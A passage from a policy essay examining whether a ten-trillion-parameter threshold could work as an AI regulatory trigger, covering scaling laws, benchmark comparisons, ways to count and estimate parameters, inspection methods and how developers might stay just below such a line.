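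A parameter threshold could help here if it applied to whoever runs the model, whether or not they built it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's concern about personal liberty has less force for a model that hardly anyone could run at home. A government could require operators to register and report incidents, at least until someone produced a smaller version below the threshold.

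## Does parameter count predict what a model can do?

A parameter threshold makes sense as a safety rule only if models above it tend to be more capable, and so potentially more dangerous, than models below it. Supporters of compute and capability thresholds think the link between size and capability is too weak. Researchers have studied this link since 2020 by training many models of different sizes and comparing the results. Their advice on how large a model should be has changed more than once.

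### Kaplan's formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave developers a strong reason to build larger models. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers, and measured each model's loss, or prediction error. When a model had plenty of data and enough training, its loss followed a simple formula:

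L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and N_c is a constant the researchers estimated from their results. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a reduction of 5%. Increasing the parameters tenfold reduces the loss by 16%.

In the formula, loss falls smoothly as models grow, with no size at which they suddenly improve. If the formula held that far, going from ten trillion to one hundred trillion parameters would lower the loss by 16%, the same as going from one billion to ten billion. Particular skills can appear more abruptly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did, but the formula doesn't predict at what size. The constant N_c is 88 trillion, which falls inside the ten-to-one-hundred-trillion range by coincidence. It is only the size at which the formula gives a loss of one, and Kaplan and colleagues point out that it depends on how text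 is split into tokens.

They also found that the arrangement of a model's parameters made little difference to its loss, which supports counting parameters. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers and a similar total. For dense models trained in the same way on the same data, parameter count therefore accounts for most of the design's effect on loss.

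Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget, C, between model size and data. They recommended increasing the number of parameters in proportion to C^0.73 and the number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute would therefore train a model about 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times as many tokens. Larger models learn more from each token, so it seemed best to train a very large model and stop early.

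Developers largely trained large models on little data relative to their parameter counts. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a model of 530 billion parameters on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter.

### Chinchilla

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were too large for their training budgets. The researchers trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Models of intermediate size had the lowest loss, because the smallest had too few parameters to make good use of the data and the largest used up the budget before they had been trained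 on enough text.

They summarised the results in a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict human writing exactly. The second term is the error added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error added by training on a limited number of tokens, D. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Adding parameters shrinks only the second term, so a huge model trained on little data still has a high loss. This helps explain why Alibaba's M6-10T could have ten trillion parameters without being especially capable.

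Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and training data at about the same rate. For dense models, the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens. On exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. GPT-3, two and a half times Chinchilla's size, scored 43.9%.

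The disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came partly from how they scheduled training. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the parameters as training goes on, and a model improves noticeably as the adjustments shrink. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and judged shorter training by checking models partway through, before the adjustments had become small. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this made short training look less effective than it is and distorted the estimate of how to balance model size and data. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller than those Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

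By the Chinchilla estimates, a dense model with one trillion parameters needs about 21 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the threshold in California's SB 53. A dense model with ten trillion parameters needs about 216 trillion tokens and 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is a hundred times the compute for ten times the size, because the data has to grow too. At one hundred trillion parameters, the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would require 2,000 trillion tokens, nearly seven times the 300 trillion that Caputo cites as the world's stock of usable text.

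### What changed after 2022

The 20-to-1 ratio was meant to give the lowest loss for a given training budget. It didn't account for the cost of running the finished model, so developers often train smaller models for longer. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). The 7-billion-parameter OLMo was trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount.

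The best ratio of training tokens to parameters isn't fixed either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to reproduce the DeepMind results, cites later research in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data. The ratio also describes dense models, and a sparse model's total parameter count is a poor guide to how much data or compute the developer used.

### Larger models when data runs out

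Chinchilla's formula also assumes that a developer can always get more text. That assumption is becoming less realistic, which has revived the argument for larger models. In *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, published by the research company Q Labs in November 2026, Vegesna, Baron and colleagues consider how to use more compute when the amount of data is fixed.

A developer in that position can train on the same text several times, but too much repetition leads a model to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. This is called overfitting, and it gets worse in larger models. Q Labs reduced it with stronger weight decay, a technique that keeps pulling parameters towards zero during training. It also used ensembles, in which several models make separate predictions and a program averages them. Its formula extends Chinchilla's:

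L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ (N/U^γ)^κ − F/(N^ν U^ε R^ρ) × (1 − 1/M)^μ

U is the number of different tokens in the dataset, R is the number of times each model trains on them, and M is the number of models in the ensemble. The fourth term is the penalty for overfitting, which disappears if each model sees the data only once. The last term is the benefit of averaging, which is zero for a single model and approaches a limit as the ensemble grows.

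For a dataset of five trillion tokens, the Chinchilla ratio gives a model of 250 billion parameters, however much compute is available. Q Labs' formula gives a total parameter count that keeps growing with compute. At 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the main American threshold, that total is about 7,000 times the Chinchilla size, or roughly 1.75 quadrillion parameters, far above the range's upper limit of one hundred trillion.

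However, this total adds up all the models in the ensemble. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the result, found that the best size for each individual model grows quickly at first and then levels off. Beyond that point, extra compute is better used on more models. The result is therefore weaker support for one enormous model than the total implies.

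The quadrillion-parameter figure is also a very long extrapolation, because it assumes that the same pattern continues for a billion times as much compute. The largest model in the experiments had 398 million parameters, the largest dataset had 400 million tokens, and the tests of the final recipe went up to 10²⁰ FLOP. The recipe worked well within that range. With 100 million tokens, its results kept improving as compute increased, while those of an earlier recipe eventually got worse. Vegesna and colleagues also cite the brain, which they estimate has about 100 trillion parameters, counting one per synapse, but that comparison is as doubtful here as it is for choosing a threshold.

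*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) compares one large model with several smaller ones. On a dataset of 100 million tokens, an ensemble of four models had a loss about 0.15 lower than the trend for a single model with the same total parameter count. Doubling the size of a single model reduced the avoidable part of its loss by less than 2%. With so little data, dividing the parameters among several models helped more than moderately increasing the parameter count.

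### Three hypothetical models

Parameter count can be a poor guide to training compute. For example, TMTPost's sparse model has ten trillion parameters, but only one trillion are active, and training it takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula C = 6ND.

Now take a dense model, also with ten trillion parameters, trained at 20 tokens per parameter. It sees 200 trillion tokens and uses every parameter on each:

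6 × 10¹³ × (2 × 10¹⁴) = 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Finally, take a dense model with only one trillion parameters, trained for much longer than the Chinchilla ratio suggests, on 100 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

| Model | Total parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-trillion sparse | 10 trillion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $63 million |
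| One-trillion dense | 1 trillion | 100 trillion | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | $420 million |
| Ten-trillion dense | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $8.4 billion |

The costs use Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10²⁶ operations. Computing has become cheaper since then, but the proportions would be the same.

A threshold based on total parameters would treat the two ten-trillion-parameter models the same, and they would take up the same amount of memory, but the dense one uses about 130 times as much training compute. The threshold would exempt the one-trillion model, although it uses almost seven times as much compute as the ten-trillion sparse model. A compute threshold of 10²⁶ would instead cover the one-trillion model and exempt the sparse one.

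The dense ten-trillion model should be the most capable if the developers use similar methods, since it has more active parameters and was trained on more data than either of the others. The other two are harder to rank. They do the same amount of arithmetic on each token, but the one-trillion model was trained on nearly seven times as much text, while the sparse model has ten times as many parameters to store what it learned. Chinchilla's formula can't rank them because it doesn't distinguish total from active parameters.

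### Small models that match larger ones

Test results show how much real models can differ in ways other than size. Version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, combines ten tests into one score. The tests cover areas including office work, command-line tasks, scientific problems and factual questions. The scores below, for models with published sizes, come from Downing's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026) and, for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

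| Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 320 billion | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 36 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 44 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 55 |

From 320 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores fall as the models get larger. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores higher than the same company's V4 Pro, which is nearly three times its size. Kimi K3 is almost nine times the size of GLM-5.3-Flash but scores only two points higher. A regulator who knew only the parameter counts would have ranked these six models badly, although six models from different developers and dates are too few to show a general trend.

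The ranking also depends on the task. Kimi K3 beats the smaller DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the overall index, but on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 and Kimi K3 scored 88.3, according to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026).

Much smaller models vary just as widely. The scores below are from version 5 of the index and aren't comparable with those in the table. Meta's Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and scores 6. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, from the Chinese recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin, both score 20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026). DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is about 20 times the size of Qwen3.8 27B and scores 33, which is 13 points more. Muse Glimmer is slightly larger than Qwen3.8 27B but scores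 14 points less.

In December 2026 an even smaller model, MiniCPM5 from the Chinese laboratory OpenBMB, outscored Muse Glimmer. Artificial Analysis' *MiniCPM5-15B-A2.5B is the highest-scoring open weights model under 4B active parameters* (2026) reports that it scored 11. MiniCPM5 has 15 billion parameters, of which 2.8 billion are active. Muse Glimmer has twice as many in total and more than ten times as many active.

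These models are all far below ten trillion parameters, and no one has published comparable results for a fully trained model above that size. A ten-trillion-parameter model might be so capable that no smaller one could match it. But several models have matched others three to nine times larger, so a model just below a ten-trillion threshold could easily be more capable than one just above it.

### Better training at the same size

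The two Kimi models are the clearest case, because K3.1 Pro has the same total and active parameter counts as K3 but scores 11 points higher. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot AI trained K3 further with large-scale reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas. The company also replaced some of the layers that compare tokens with one another, mainly so that long texts would take less computation to process.

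The improvement also appears outside standard tests. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they handle real users' tasks, using signals such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. From more than 17,500 sessions with K3.1 Pro, it estimated that the model did 5.1% better than average, compared with 0.9% for K3. A definition based on a parameter threshold would not capture any of this improvement.

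More reinforcement learning may still improve models considerably. Reflection AI, an American developer, used it to train Beam, a sparse model with 501 billion parameters, for four weeks on about 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. The company says that Beam's scores were still rising when the run ended. A compute threshold that includes training after pretraining would count the compute used in this run, but it wouldn't measure how much the run improved the model.

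Distillation can also raise a small model's ability without adding parameters, because the larger model supplies worked solutions that the small one would rarely have found. DeepSeek measured this effect in its January 2025 paper on R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. It fine-tuned several smaller models on about 800,000 training examples produced with R1. On a 2024 mathematics competition, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 79.8% for R1. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without examples from R1, solved 47%.

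The distilled model had less than a twentieth of R1's parameters but came fairly close to it in this one subject. Large models still matter, though, because DeepSeek needed R1 to make the small model.

### More computation while the model is in use

A smaller model can also make up for its size by doing more work on each problem. Help Net Security describes a rough formula that Reflection AI uses to compare models:

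Computation per answer = 2 × active parameters × tokens generated

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 16 billion active parameters and Kimi K3 has 104 billion. By this formula, the DeepSeek model could generate 6.5 times as many tokens with the same computation, and use them to plan, check its work or try a different approach. The formula leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt and compare tokens with one another, so Help Net Security advises treating the results as approximate.

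Artificial Analysis found that Nanbeige4.3-33B and Qwen3.8 27B have the same index score, but that Nanbeige used about 158,000 tokens per task and Qwen 110,000. Because Nanbeige is also slightly larger, the formula gives it about 1.8 times as much computation per task. Most of that difference comes from token use, which parameter counts don't show.

The same model can score higher when it is given more attempts or tools. On ZeroBench, a set of difficult visual puzzles, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 29.8% of the problems on an average attempt, and 39% when testers counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right. Five attempts take about five times the computation, and in practice someone still has to recognise the right answer. Tools can help more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the model scored 51.1% without tools and 70% with them, according to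 IT之家.

Longer answers may also explain part of the gap between the two Kimi models. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens during the index tests, which Artificial Analysis calls very verbose; the median for similar models was 87 million. A fair comparison of models of different sizes would therefore have to hold constant both the training compute and the compute each model can use per task.

### What size still buys

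The strongest recent evidence that parameter count matters comes from tests of factual knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models up to 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, from widely known facts to the work of little-known researchers. Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of parameter count accounted for about 91% of the variation in scores.

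Li explains that a model has to store arbitrary facts, such as the year a particular museum opened, because it can't work them out from general principles. Experiments suggest that language models can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. By contrast, one good reasoning method can solve many problems, so better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters.

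That distinction helps reconcile two lines of research. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measured open models' ability relative to their size and found that it was rising steadily. *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) cites a doubling time of about 3.3 months. Li looked for the same trend in factual recall, using 100 models with known release dates, and found practically none. Newer models of a given size reason better than older ones, but their knowledge of obscure facts is not noticeably greater.

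For sparse models, total parameters predicted Li's results better than active parameters did, accounting for 67% of the variation compared with 41%. This is an advantage of a threshold based on total parameters, because a sparse model with ten trillion parameters might take little compute to train and still store a great deal of knowledge.

How much a larger model's extra knowledge matters for safety depends on the danger. Some harmful projects may require obscure technical knowledge, which a very large model could supply without an internet connection. But a smaller model with a search tool can look up published facts, and research that Li cites found that this works well for the less popular facts models tend to get wrong. Extra knowledge is most worrying when it is hard to find by searching, for instance because it is scattered across thousands of documents.

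Size also helps within a family of models that a developer trains in the same way on the same data, so the largest version is normally the best. Kaplan's and Chinchilla's formulas both predict this, and Li cites a study of the BLOOM family in which size accounted for 98% of the variation in accuracy on rare facts. The exceptions in the index table mostly involve different developers, or newer training methods at the same company.

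Developers' spending also suggests that size helps. Moonshot AI nearly tripled the size of its models between Kimi K2 and K3, and MiniMax planned a sixfold jump. Larger models need more memory and chips for as long as people use them, so companies would have little reason to build them if smaller ones did just as well. Their decisions show that they expect size to help, though not by how much. Sparse designs also make additional parameters fairly cheap, because they add much more to memory costs than to training costs.

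### Separating size from compute

Most evidence that parameter count predicts capability does not separate the effect of parameter count from that of training compute. In a family of dense models trained on the same tokens, the largest model also uses the most compute. Li's 93 models present a similar problem, since developers usually train larger models with more compute. A regulator who already knows a model's training compute needs to know how much the parameter count improves predictions of what the model can do.

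Compute alone is a reasonable guide to test scores among models of a similar generation. Epoch AI checked this by using benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models whose actual compute was known. Its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error for a named model was a factor of 4.6, for DeepSeek-V2. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use so much extra computation when answering. Its data dates from about mid-2025, and reasoning models have become much more common since then.

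The cleanest way to isolate the effect of total parameters would be to train several sparse models with the same data, compute and number of active parameters, but different numbers of experts. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* used this design for its series of models with fewer than a billion parameters. A useful experiment for a ten-trillion threshold would need models with perhaps one, three and ten trillion total parameters, all given the same later training and the same computation per task. Testers would have to measure dangerous abilities, with and without search tools, as well as loss.

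Results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Hoffmann and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which the benefit of adding experts shrank as models grew, though they suspected that the benefit looked too small because the amount of training data was fixed. Training three models at the scale of TMTPost's example would cost about $190 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, so a government is unlikely to pay for the experiment. Large developers probably run smaller versions of this experiment whenever they choose how many experts to use, and regulators could ask for the results.

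A cheaper approach would be to test statistically, across existing models, whether total parameters improve predictions of dangerous abilities after accounting for active parameters, training compute and release date. Outsiders lack much of this information for leading models, but the European Commission could obtain some of it under the AI Act.

If total parameters added almost nothing to predictions based on compute, a parameter threshold would only be a less accurate version of a compute threshold. There would be a good case for using parameters alongside compute if they strongly predicted some dangerous ability, such as recalling specialised knowledge without a search tool. A single ten-trillion-parameter model from ByteDance or xAI could not settle this, however well it performed, because its developer would almost certainly have changed the data and training methods too.

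## Can a parameter count be checked, and can a developer design around it?

A parameter threshold works only if the developer and the regulator arrive at the same number. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* asked how a law could define the size of such a system, including which metric it would use, who would measure it, and whether anyone could write the rule without loopholes. Counting parameters settles the metric but leaves several choices about what to count.

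### What to include in the count

The choice between total and active parameters has the largest effect. TMTPost's hypothetical sparse model would meet a ten-trillion threshold only if the rule counted total parameters. The active count is also easier to change after training, because an operator can set the router to pick fewer experts for each token, though this usually lowers quality. Lawmakers worried about stored knowledge or the hardware a model needs should count total parameters, while those worried about computation would do better to measure compute directly.

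Some models use the same parameters in more than one place. Many language models, for example, use a single table both to turn incoming tokens into numbers and to score the possible next tokens. In GPT-3, such a table holds about 0.6 billion of the 175 billion parameters, so counting it twice would raise the total by less than 1%.

How shared parameters are counted would matter much more for a model that passes text through the same layers repeatedly. If a developer ran a one-trillion-parameter stack of layers ten times for each token, counting each stored parameter once would give one trillion, far below the threshold. Counting every use would give ten trillion, but that number really measures how much arithmetic the model does, and an inspector could not get it from the file's tables alone. Sharing can also change during training, as it did in M6-10T, whose parameter total jumped partway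 through.

Storing weights at lower precision doesn't change the parameter count, but it can lead to miscounts. Software for four-bit models often packs two parameters into one byte, so a script that treats each byte as one parameter would report half the true total. These files usually also contain scaling numbers, which convert small blocks of compressed weights back to their proper scale. A rule should therefore count the parameters as they were before compression. If it set the limit in terabytes instead, a developer could get under it by lowering the precision, without removing any parameters.

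### Recommendation models

A literal ten-trillion-parameter threshold would have covered a model that Meta was using in 2021 for tasks such as predicting what people would click on. *Software-Hardware Co-design for Fast and Scalable Training of Deep Learning Recommendation Models* (Mudigere, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives its size as 12 trillion parameters. Nearly all of them are in embedding tables, which store a row of numbers for each item in a category, such as each user, post or page. The largest tables have about ten billion rows and 256 columns, or 2.56 trillion parameters each, so five of them would account for the whole model. The rest of the network has seven layers with an average width of 490. If each layer has 490 × 490 parameters, the seven layers have about 1.7 million in total.

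For each prediction, the model looks up the few rows it needs and ignores the others, so a larger table adds almost no computation (Lian, Yuan and colleagues, 2021, *Persia*). Persia is a training system from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, which tested it on Google's public cloud with a recommendation model of 100 trillion parameters, the top of the range. Like BaGuaLu's 174-trillion-parameter run, this was a test of capacity and is not evidence of a fully trained model. But the software is free to download, and Kuaishou published the settings so that others could repeat the test.

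Compute thresholds don't have this problem. Mudigere and colleagues trained Meta's model on 128 Nvidia A100 chips. Those chips, running at full speed, would need almost eight years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, based on Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100.

Recommendation models of this kind are still in wide use. *NestPipe* (2026), a paper on training them, says that those used in industry often have trillions of parameters. EDGE Insights' *Supercharging AI progress* left Meta's model out of a chart of large AI models, calling it an outlier with no comparable equivalents. Lawmakers who wanted to exclude such models would have to write an exception into the law.

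Leaving embedding tables out of the count would make little difference to a model like GPT-3, but it would give developers a reason to move more of a language model's stored knowledge into lookup tables. It would be safer to count every parameter and apply the rule only to general-purpose models, as the EU does with its compute thresholds. A system that only predicts clicks would then be exempt at any size.

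### Where one model ends

A rule about the size of a model also needs a definition of "model". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. They propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, while a system also includes other components, such as a user interface.

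On a plain reading of that definition, a collection of documents that a model searches would not count towards its size, but an adapter probably would. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters trained to change a model's behaviour without altering its original parameters. Suppose a model has 9.95 trillion parameters and a customer adds an adapter with 100 billion. If adapters count, the customer has created a model above the threshold and might take on all the duties that come with it. If they don't, the original developer could sell its model and a set of adapters separately and stay below the threshold.

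When regulators accused Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, of violating people's privacy, it replied that its algorithm was separate from its database of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent faces. Clearview could keep operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law, but the developer of a very large language model could make a similar argument about a separate table holding trillions of numbers.

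Several models can also work as one. The 2023 brief for a treaty with a 500-million-parameter limit therefore covers "combinations of models". Read broadly, that phrase could include a start-up whose app sends some questions to one company's six-trillion-parameter model and others to a rival's five-trillion-parameter model. If combinations don't count, a developer could train ten different models of one trillion parameters each and average their predictions, as Q Labs does with much smaller ones.

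A reasonable compromise would be to add together the parameters of models that one developer trains or releases to work as a unit. Identical copies should count once, since a hundred agents running on the same 100-billion-parameter model have only 100 billion distinct parameters between them.

### Estimates for closed models

Anyone can count the parameters of a model with downloadable weights, so users would soon catch a developer that published a false number. For closed models, outsiders have to infer the size from how the model behaves, and their estimates vary widely.

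Li's test of obscure facts can estimate a closed model's size by comparing its score with those of open models. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, instead gives a model short fragments from 37 famous works, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and asks for the next word. Larger models tend to remember more of these texts. He worked out the relationship between score and size from 19 dense open models. When he left each one out in turn, the method estimated its size to within a factor of two.

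Both methods have produced estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Li's estimate changed considerably after *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a re-analysis by two other researchers, found problems in the first version of his paper. The code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to his description, and more than 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers.

| Source | Method | Estimated parameters |
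|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | Obscure facts, with reasoning | 5.3 trillion |
| Li, first version | Obscure facts, without reasoning | 2.4 trillion |
| Li, revised version | Obscure facts, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion (range 0.5 to 5.1 trillion) |
| Li, revised version | Obscure facts, without reasoning | 1.3 trillion |
| Nikolić | Next word in famous texts | 0.87 trillion (at least 0.43 trillion) |

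The highest estimate is about six times the lowest. Nikolić's estimate is probably too low if Opus 4.6 is a sparse model, because his formula assumes a dense one. He also tested 16 open sparse models, and his lower bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of their true sizes. Since none exceeded the true size, a lower bound above ten trillion parameters would be useful evidence for a regulator. However, his highest lower bound for any closed model is 433 billion.

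Estimates of the size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, fall on both sides of a ten-trillion threshold. The first version of Li's paper put it at 9.7 trillion parameters, and the re-analysis reduced that to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. In a reply to the re-analysis, he tried several scoring rules and sets of comparison models, which gave results from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion. He concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

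Developers can also distort these estimates, even by accident. Li's estimates for Claude Opus without reasoning fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. The later versions refuse to answer more often, which lowers their scores, and he doesn't think the models shrank. A company that wanted its model to look small could train it to decline obscure questions. Nikolić also assumes that developers aren't trying to hide a model's size.

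A third method relies less on what a model has memorized. At its last step, a language model turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every possible next token. Because the internal list is much shorter than the list of tokens, the scores vary together in ways that reveal the internal list's length. Providers have restricted access to these scores, perhaps because earlier researchers used them to find this length. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate this length using only the probability of each token the model produces, then use the model's response time to estimate its number of layers and parameters.

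For open models above three billion parameters, the method's estimates of total parameter count were off by about 53% on average. An error that size could make a ten-trillion-parameter model look like anything from about five trillion to 15 trillion. The method also needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 at a dollar per million tokens. A provider could probably make the estimates less accurate by adding random delays to its replies.

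Executives sometimes announce a model's parameter count. In June 2026 Elon Musk said that Grok 4.5 was based on a model with 1.5 trillion parameters. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026) adds that the model then handling Grok's traffic on X had 0.5 trillion. The article doesn't name that model. If it was Grok 4.20, the versions of Li's method have estimated its size at 110 billion, 540 billion and 689 billion. Musk is in a better position to know than any outsider, but he didn't specify in his post whether he meant total or active parameters, and nobody outside the company can confirm the figure.

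### What an inspector could confirm

An inspector with access to the developer's computers could get an exact count from the stored model file. Confirming that customers are using that model is harder. The inspector could run the stored model on new prompts and compare its answers with those from the public service. This check is worthwhile because, in research Li cites, 11 of 31 services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's own weights.

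Memory use provides a second check. A developer that declares nine trillion parameters at four bits each needs 4.5 terabytes for the weights. If every copy of the service takes up eight terabytes, the inspector should ask what the rest is for. The extra memory may have an innocent use, since the chips also hold a running record of each user's text. Memory use can therefore set an upper limit on a model's size, but it can't establish the exact size.

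Memory use is an even rougher guide during training. Mudigere and colleagues calculated that Meta's 12-trillion-parameter model would have needed 96 terabytes with a simple approach that uses four bytes for each parameter and another four for a value the training software keeps to help adjust it. They reduced this to 24 terabytes by storing the tables at 16 bits and keeping one such value per row instead of one per parameter. An inspector who knew only that a training run used 96 terabytes could not tell whether the model had 12 trillion parameters or 48 trillion.

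Hardware records give a less exact figure for training compute. Our World in Data gives the example of a laboratory that discloses training a model on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 45 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so at full speed the run would come to

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × (45 × 86,400) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the main American threshold. The inspector would need the developer's own logs to tell which figure was closer to the truth, whereas a parameter count requires no assumption about speed.

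Before training ends, the parameter count is easier to confirm than total compute if the developer cooperates. Any saved copy of the model can confirm the planned count, unless the model grows during training as M6-10T did. Compute accumulates over weeks or months, so an early inspector can only project the total from the planned length of the run. If the developer reports nothing, compute is easier to detect, because a cloud company's records can reveal a large run but would not show the parameter count.

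Brookings expected that a moratorium would have to rely on self-reporting and that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are so widely available. This prediction seems too pessimistic for a dense ten-trillion-parameter model, whose final training run would cost billions of dollars. The prediction is more plausible for a sparse model of the same size that costs $63 million to train, especially if the developer owns its chips.

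### Staying just below the line

A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to build models just below it, which is easy with a sparse model. Suppose a developer plans a ten-trillion-parameter model with 896 experts per layer, the same number as Kimi K3. Leaving out nine experts in each layer would reduce the total to about 9.9 trillion. The model would still use the same number of parameters for each token and take the same compute to train, and users would be unlikely to notice a difference.

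A developer of a dense model could stay below ten trillion parameters by training a smaller model on more text. Training eight trillion parameters on 250 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the same as training ten trillion parameters on 200 trillion tokens. The smaller model would also need a fifth less arithmetic per token in use. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and the same compute, so a cut of one-fifth might reduce ability only slightly, provided the developer could find the extra text.

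The smaller model would probably store fewer facts. In Li's tests, accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If that held at this scale, cutting a model by a fifth would lower accuracy by about 1.5 points, and halving it would lower accuracy by about five.

Designing around a parameter count in this way could make a model easier to steal and use. Halving the parameters of a ten-trillion-parameter model would halve its file size, so a thief could copy it in half the time and run it on half the hardware.

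Regulators in other fields have long dealt with people who stay just below a threshold. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting up a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms, prohibits companies from dividing up their services to get around its size thresholds. It also lets the European Commission apply the law's rules to a company that falls below them.

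A ban on deliberate avoidance would be harder to enforce for AI models than for bank deposits. Someone who makes six deposits of $9,000 rarely has a good explanation, but a developer can always say that it chose 9.9 trillion parameters because a smaller model is cheaper to run. An anti-avoidance clause would work better if it didn't depend on motive. For instance, it could automatically add together adapters, lookup tables and models that a developer releases as a unit.

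That would not catch a single model with 9.9 trillion parameters, so the regulator would also need the power to designate models below the threshold, as the European Commission already can under the AI Act. A developer could then no longer tell from the file alone whether the rule applied, which would remove some of the certainty that makes a parameter threshold attractive. The law could limit this uncertainty by setting a size below which the regulator may not designate a model, and by requiring evidence that any designated model is as capable as those above the threshold.

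## Where would the line be set, and how would it be moved?

Lawmakers still have to choose a threshold, even if a regulator can designate models below it. They can start by comparing a proposed parameter count with the compute thresholds already in force.

### Converting compute into parameters

A developer who follows Chinchilla's ratio trains a dense model on 20 tokens per parameter, so D is 20N and the formula C = 6ND becomes

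C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

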